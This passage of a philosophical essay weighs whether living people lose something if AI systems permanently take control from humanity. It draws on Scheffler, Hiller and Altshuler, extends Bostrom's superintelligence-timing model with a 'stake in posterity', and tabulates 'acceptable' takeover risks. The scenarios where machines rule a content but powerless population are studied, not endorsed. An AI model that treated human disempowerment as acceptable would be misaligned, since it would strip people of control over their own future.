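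The contentment of later generations might be suspect if rulers shaped their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people alive today can shape what later generations want, while later generations can't do the same to them. Rulers who supplied all of a population's schooling and entertainment could shape its desires far more. The encyclopedia entry also notes that a person's preferences depend on her state of mind and may change unpredictably, so satisfying them is a doubtful measure of how well she is doing. But people adapt to their circumstances in free societies too, and most of what anyone likes comes from upbringing. If the rulers neither deceive nor drug anyone, the population's contentment can't be dismissed as fake.

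A better argument is that being content with an arrangement is different from having a say in it. If people in case A are happy to leave things to machines, the machines run things partly because people are happy with it. In case C the machines would run things whatever people thought, so a great-grandchild who hates the arrangement is stuck with it. Contentment also doesn't justify denying people the power to change the arrangement. Satisfied people would rarely use that power, so letting them have it should do little harm.

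It also matters whose complaint it is. Suppose a father pays a boarding school to teach his daughter, and the school lets her play all day instead. She loves it and doesn't want to leave. She may have no complaint, but he does, because she can't release the school from what it owes him. Similarly, if the living owe it to Mara not to destroy the conditions for work like hers, her successors can't waive that duty by being happy. But if the father had only wanted his daughter to enjoy herself, he would have no complaint, and neither would anyone who only wanted later people to be happy, as long as those people were content.

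The father's complaint is reasonable because education is worth having even for a child who would rather play. A defender of Mara similarly has to hold that it is good for people to have a real part in directing their common life even when they don't miss it, much as Thompson holds that losing a heritage can harm people who don't suffer from the loss. If self-government is good only because it protects people from bad rulers, then reliably good rulers make it unnecessary, and the only remaining worry is whether they will stay good. If it is good only because people want it, people in case C lose nothing.

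She needn't claim that a life without it is bad, since a medieval peasant could live well without it. But she needs more than her own conviction, because the mason was equally sure that worship was good for people who didn't want it. Dees's argument doesn't require taking sides between them. He cites his Confederate ancestor's cause as an example of how passionately people can believe in something immoral, and concludes that our own judgements about value may be just as mistaken. If so, it matters that later people can correct them.

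This reason is weaker if the AI rulers would correct human mistakes better than people would. Someone who is confident of that, and values self-government only for its results, has no reason to think Mara still has a complaint once her successors are content. But she may still have one if it also matters that people work out for themselves how to live.

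## How much weight does the complaint carry?

A legitimate complaint can still be slight. Powerful AI systems might cure people who will otherwise die within a few years, which gives those people a strong reason to want the systems soon. That reason has to be weighed against Mara's hopes for later breeders. If a claim in Scheffler's lectures is true, Mara's hopes would easily outweigh that reason.

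He claims that the existence of later people, whom we don't know or love, "matters more to us than our own survival", and more than the survival of those we do love. He notes that everyone now alive will be dead before long, yet nobody regards this as a catastrophe. World leaders hold no emergency meetings about it, and it isn't on anybody's list of the world's major problems. But he thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if births stopped. He infers that, in some respects, they care more about humanity's survival than about their own. This goes well beyond the afterlife conjecture, which makes no such comparison.

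### Apples, oranges and immortality

Scheffler compares the familiar fact that each of us will die with sudden news about humanity. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* argues that this comparison seems unfair. People have always known that they will die, and they choose their projects accordingly. Nobody who expects to live eighty years sets out to document the death of every star. Sudden news of one's own death would be a better match, and a person who learns that she has a month to live does give up many of her projects. An even better match would be immortals who discover that they have become mortal. Their projects might have spanned millennia, and the news would probably wreck most of them.

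Scheffler accepts that people who grew up thinking they were immortal and learned the truth in middle age would take it very badly, but he attributes this to the change in what they expected. Altshuler thinks the discovery would also overturn their whole idea of what they could do. He concludes that the future matters to us, but that we have no basis for saying it matters *more* than our own survival, because all our plans already assume that we will die. He sees caring about later people as an adaptation to mortality, because someone who can't finish much in one lifetime has good reason to join work that others will carry on.

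Scheffler also observes that people who don't believe in heaven are much less likely to lose confidence in their worldly pursuits than people who don't believe humanity has a future. Altshuler gives much the same answer, that even devout believers plan their lives on earth around the years they expect to have, so their work never depended on heaven.

Altshuler also suggests that humanity's future matters to people partly because it offers them a modest kind of personal survival. Parfit thought that survival was a matter of degree. Death breaks the direct links between a person's experiences and later ones, but other links remain, such as people's memories of her and things they do because of her advice. If Altshuler is right, the stake is clearly a person's own, as a complaint requires. But then Mara loses less in case C, because people there could remember her, eat her apples and follow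 her advice without having any influence over the future. The desire to leave traces explains why she would mind leaving none better than it explains why she would mind being remembered by people without that influence.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, finds a mistake in the logic. In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive will die and nobody will come after them. People who call this catastrophic are reacting to the combination, so we can't tell from their reaction which part is worse.

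He illustrates this with a traveller who crosses a desert without water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. She can manage with one kind of fruit but will die without any. Suppose having both is worth 110 to her, having only oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0. Losing the apples first lowers the value of what she has by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100, so the oranges seem ten times as valuable. But if she had lost the oranges first, the apples would have seemed more valuable by the same reasoning. In Scheffler's argument, our own long survival is like the fruit she lost first, because we have already lost it.

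A defender of Scheffler might say that fruit is only a means of staying alive, whereas people matter in themselves and can't replace one another. Hiller answers that future people are replaceable in a way present people aren't. We wouldn't think it a tragedy if different but equally happy people came to exist in 2100, but nobody could replace the daughter Mara loves. He suspects that many people, perhaps most, would choose indefinitely long lives for the present generation over an endless succession of later generations, though he calls this an armchair conjecture. Someone who expects a very long life to be tedious might choose differently.

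These criticisms refute the comparison but not Mara's complaint, which doesn't require her to care about her successors more than about staying alive. Hiller considers the reply that people do die, so what they would want if they didn't is irrelevant. He rejects it because he wants to know what people value most deeply, but it seems right for Mara's purposes. Since she will die, she has good reason to protect her successors' future. It also follows that this future would matter much less to her if she didn't have to die, and some people hope AI will bring us closer to that by greatly extending human life.

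### What people say and do

How much people care about later generations is an empirical question, as Hiller says, and the evidence he reviews is mixed. He reports a consensus among environmental economists and psychologists that people heavily discount benefits to later generations, meaning they value them less because they come later. Climate change seems to support this. He doubts that people would be so reckless with the climate if they expected to suffer most of the harm themselves.

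But what people buy may be a poor guide to what they value. Hiller cites the philosopher Katie McShane, who argues that economists typically study unreflective choices, which don't reveal what people value for its own sake. He also notes some evidence that people discount benefits to later generations much as they discount benefits within their own generation. If so, their behaviour may reflect impatience more than indifference to strangers.

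Psychologists have also studied what Erik Erikson called generativity, a concern for later generations that includes a desire to leave a lasting legacy. Erikson thought people develop it in good conditions, especially as they grow older, and Hiller mentions evidence for it collected by the psychologist Dan McAdams. Generativity describes Mara well, but we can't infer from it what she would give up for her successors.

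Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested attitudes to extinction in experiments published in 2019, with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Without further prompting, most participants disagreed. They wanted to prevent extinction, but they didn't find it uniquely bad compared with a disaster from which humanity could recover. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences.

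So people seem to show concern for the future more clearly when an outcome doesn't involve mass death, which is roughly the situation in case B. But these participants were judging how bad an outcome would be, not how much they themselves would lose. Someone might call case C terrible and still be unwilling to give up a summer holiday to prevent it. The experiments were also about extinction, so we can learn little from them about how people would view a comfortable population without power.

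### Does it matter that the loss is permanent?

Scheffler noticed that people take the eventual end of humanity calmly. Altshuler adds that they often imagine it as so far away that the species is practically eternal.

The same should apply to disempowerment. If it began in the year 50,000, hardly anyone alive today would have a stake in preventing it, even though it would still be permanent. They would have more to complain about if it began in 2061, because they think about and plan for that period.

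When the loss starts may matter more to them than whether it ever ends. Suppose people in case C regain their influence after three hundred years. By then nobody could carry on Mara's programme in anything like the way she intended, so a three-hundred-year loss is nearly as bad for her as an endless one. A suffragist would care more about the difference, because later women could win back what she had worked for. So might anyone who hoped that someone would eventually take up the work she left behind. Even Mara's notebooks might be useful to a breeder in 2400, if breeders were running orchards again.

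Mara's plans run out after three generations, which limits how heavy her complaint can be. Someone who adds up the value of all future lives will find a permanent loss vastly worse than a temporary one, but Mara's complaint can't grow in the same proportion. However, permanence may matter psychologically for reasons that have little to do with how many centuries it covers. A distant end may not trouble people partly because the future they can imagine still looks open, and permanent disempowerment in 2061 would close that future.

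### A chance of 1,400 years

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts what the living have at stake very differently. He asks how much risk people alive today should accept in exchange for what superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than humans) could do for them, above all in medicine. He deliberately leaves out the interests of people who don't yet exist, though he says those interests deserve a separate analysis.

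His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

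(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If the risk is 50 per cent, people can expect to live 700 years on average, and if it is 90 per cent they can still expect 140. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

The 97 per cent isn't a recommendation, and Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His later models allow people to wait while research makes the technology safer. In one table appended to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls by a tenth each year and people discount future years at 3 per cent. Under those assumptions, it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 5 per cent, after 2.6 years if it starts at 20 per cent, and after 11.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

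The figure also depends heavily on how much people value distant years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, 40 years count as about 18 and 1,400 years as about 33, so the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls to about 44 per cent. Bostrom separately allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that could either double their remaining life or end it immediately. But the adjustment he takes from health economics, applied alone to the simple model, lowers the highest acceptable risk only to about 93 per cent.

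All these figures concern the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom says the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because such a system might not kill everyone. If it let people live out the 40 years they would have had anyway, launching it couldn't shorten anyone's life, so even a tiny chance of success would make it worthwhile.

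In the model, the living therefore lose nothing in a takeover that everybody survives. By its reasoning, someone could accept a 99 per cent chance of humanity losing control for good, as long as people stayed alive and comfortable.

### Whose preferences count

Bostrom does consider what people want for others. An old woman might gain from an early launch but prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait until it is safer. Young people might prefer an earlier launch for the sake of their parents. He thinks these concerns might come to "roughly a wash". If we give extra weight to worse-off people, who tend to be older, their concern for younger people might favour a slightly later date.

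But this covers only concern for people who already exist. In a footnote, Bostrom says people's stated preferences about timing may differ from what is best for them in a narrow sense, and one reason he gives is that they may have "non-person-affecting preferences, such as over possible future generations". He says no more about such preferences in that paper.

Bostrom's label is questionable because a living person can have preferences about future generations, and it may be bad for her if they go unfulfilled. On Parfit's Success Theory, Mara's hope for her orchard is partly a preference about her own life. If she wants humanity to flourish only because that would be good for the world, the label fits better, and Bostrom can reasonably leave the preference out of a study of what is good for the living. The footnote treats both preferences alike.

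Haggstrom objects more broadly in *Full speed ahead!* that most of Bostrom's analysis counts people's experienced well-being but not their preferences, so it leaves out his own concern for future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and people's first reactions to such questions may be unreliable. But Haggstrom points out that it is paternalistic to dismiss those reactions as confused and launch superintelligence for people's own good.

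Bostrom's measure of quality could in principle include whatever makes a year of life better for the person living it, not just pleasure. But it applies only to years of life, so nothing that happens after someone's death can affect it. For Mara, the result is the same as if only experiences counted.

### Adding the stake to the sum

Bostrom's simple model can be extended to include a stake in posterity, though he doesn't do this. The values here are invented to show how the calculation works.

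Suppose a takeover leaves a person alive for the same 40 years but destroys her stake, and that this is as bad for her as losing s years of life. A successful launch gives her 1,400 years. If nobody launches, she has 40 years and keeps her stake. Let x now be the probability of takeover. Launching is better for her if

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × (40 − s) > 40, which simplifies to x < 1,360 / (1,360 + s).

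The 1,360 is the number of years she gains if all goes well. Bostrom also considers a much more modest success, in which life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. The gain is then 20 years, and the formula becomes x < 20 / (20 + s).

| Value of the stake (s) | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 1,360 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | Anything short of 100% | Anything short of 100% |
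| 10 years | 99% | 67% |
| 40 years | 97% | 33% |
| 1,360 years | 50% | 1% |

When s is 40, losing the stake is as bad for her as losing the rest of her life, so surviving a takeover is no better than dying at the launch, and the acceptable risk is again 97 per cent. To bring that risk down to 50 per cent, the stake would have to be worth 34 times as much as the rest of her life, and it is hard to believe that anyone's is. If success really means another 1,360 years, a stake of any believable size hardly changes the acceptable risk.

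If the gain is 20 years, a stake worth 10 years already matters a good deal. So the weight of the complaint depends at least as much on how much people value the extra centuries as on how much they value posterity. Someone who thinks seventy or eighty years make a full life may gain little from living to 1,400. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age now seems unappealing mainly because of illness, loneliness and poor prospects. Scheffler, however, thinks our lives would lose their value if we never died. People who see their lives as one stage in a long succession of generations may have a large stake in posterity but little wish for the extra centuries.

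If the takeover kills people, a person loses both her 40 years and her stake, and the limit becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + s), or about 94 per cent when s is 40. She might also lose her stake even if the launch goes well, if nobody could ever overrule the superintelligence. If she would lose her stake either way, and a takeover would not kill her, launching is better for her only if x < 1 − s/1,360. This makes little difference when s is small, but when s is 1,360 no risk is acceptable.

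### What s would have to measure

The number s must measure how much worse a person's own life goes when her stake is defeated, so it leaves out her regret about the world, her daughter's losses and any distress at the news.

Health economists have a method that looks suitable, which is to ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up for better health. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Researchers could similarly ask Mara how many years she would give up to ensure that people keep their influence.

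Mara's answer would be hard to interpret, because what people are willing to sacrifice shows how much they care, and they can care a great deal about things that do them no good. A soldier may give up his life for his country without thinking he gains by it. Mara's neighbour might offer as many years as she does, although on the Success Theory the loss of his hopes doesn't make his own life worse. Mara also can't offer more years than she has left, so if she expects to live another 25, the method can't measure a stake worth 100.

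Some grounds for complaint can't be measured in years. Thompson's account lets the neighbour make a claim about fairness, which is just as strong even if case C leaves his life no worse. Setting s at zero would be correct for him but would leave out his complaint.

An average gain also doesn't show that anyone may impose the risk. The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison would normally decide for herself whether to have the operation, but nobody can launch superintelligence for one person and not for another. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence early than the young, healthy and comfortable. Haggstrom criticises him for saying nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's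 population.

If a majority outvoted Mara, she would still have a complaint, but the developers would have taken her into account. The vote would also let people weigh their own stake in posterity without anyone having to measure s. Like the imagined vote of 2061, though, it couldn't bind people born later.

### If the living lived for centuries

If superintelligence did extend life to 1,400 years, people would live to see much of what they now think of as the distant future. Mara could finish the orchard herself. If she lost her influence in 2061, she would still be alive and could object to her own loss of control like everyone else. Much of people's current stake in posterity would become ordinary self-interest.

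That objection does not depend on a theory of harm after death, and it could be a weighty one. Suppose that life without any influence is comfortable but 10 per cent worse than life with it. Over 1,400 years, that would be as bad as losing 140 years. But if even a takeover gave people 1,400 years of life without influence, that would be worth 1,260 years to them, against the 40 they would otherwise have had. They could object that they were entitled to influence as well, but they would find it hard to say that the launch had left them worse off overall.

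People who expected to live that long might also care less about those who came after them. Altshuler thinks concern for later generations is an adaptation to mortality, and Hiller's traveller would worry less about her oranges if she had apples again. But their concern needn't disappear. At Bostrom's death rate, half the people alive at the launch would be dead within about 970 years. People with centuries ahead of them might also start projects that would take ten thousand years and need successors to finish them.

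None of this helps someone who dies before the treatments arrive. Suppose the launch comes soon after Mara's death and leads to a takeover. She had no chance of the extra years, so she has no gain to set against s, however small s is. People who are old or ill now have the strongest reason to want superintelligence quickly, but those who die too soon to benefit from it can then lose only their stake in posterity.
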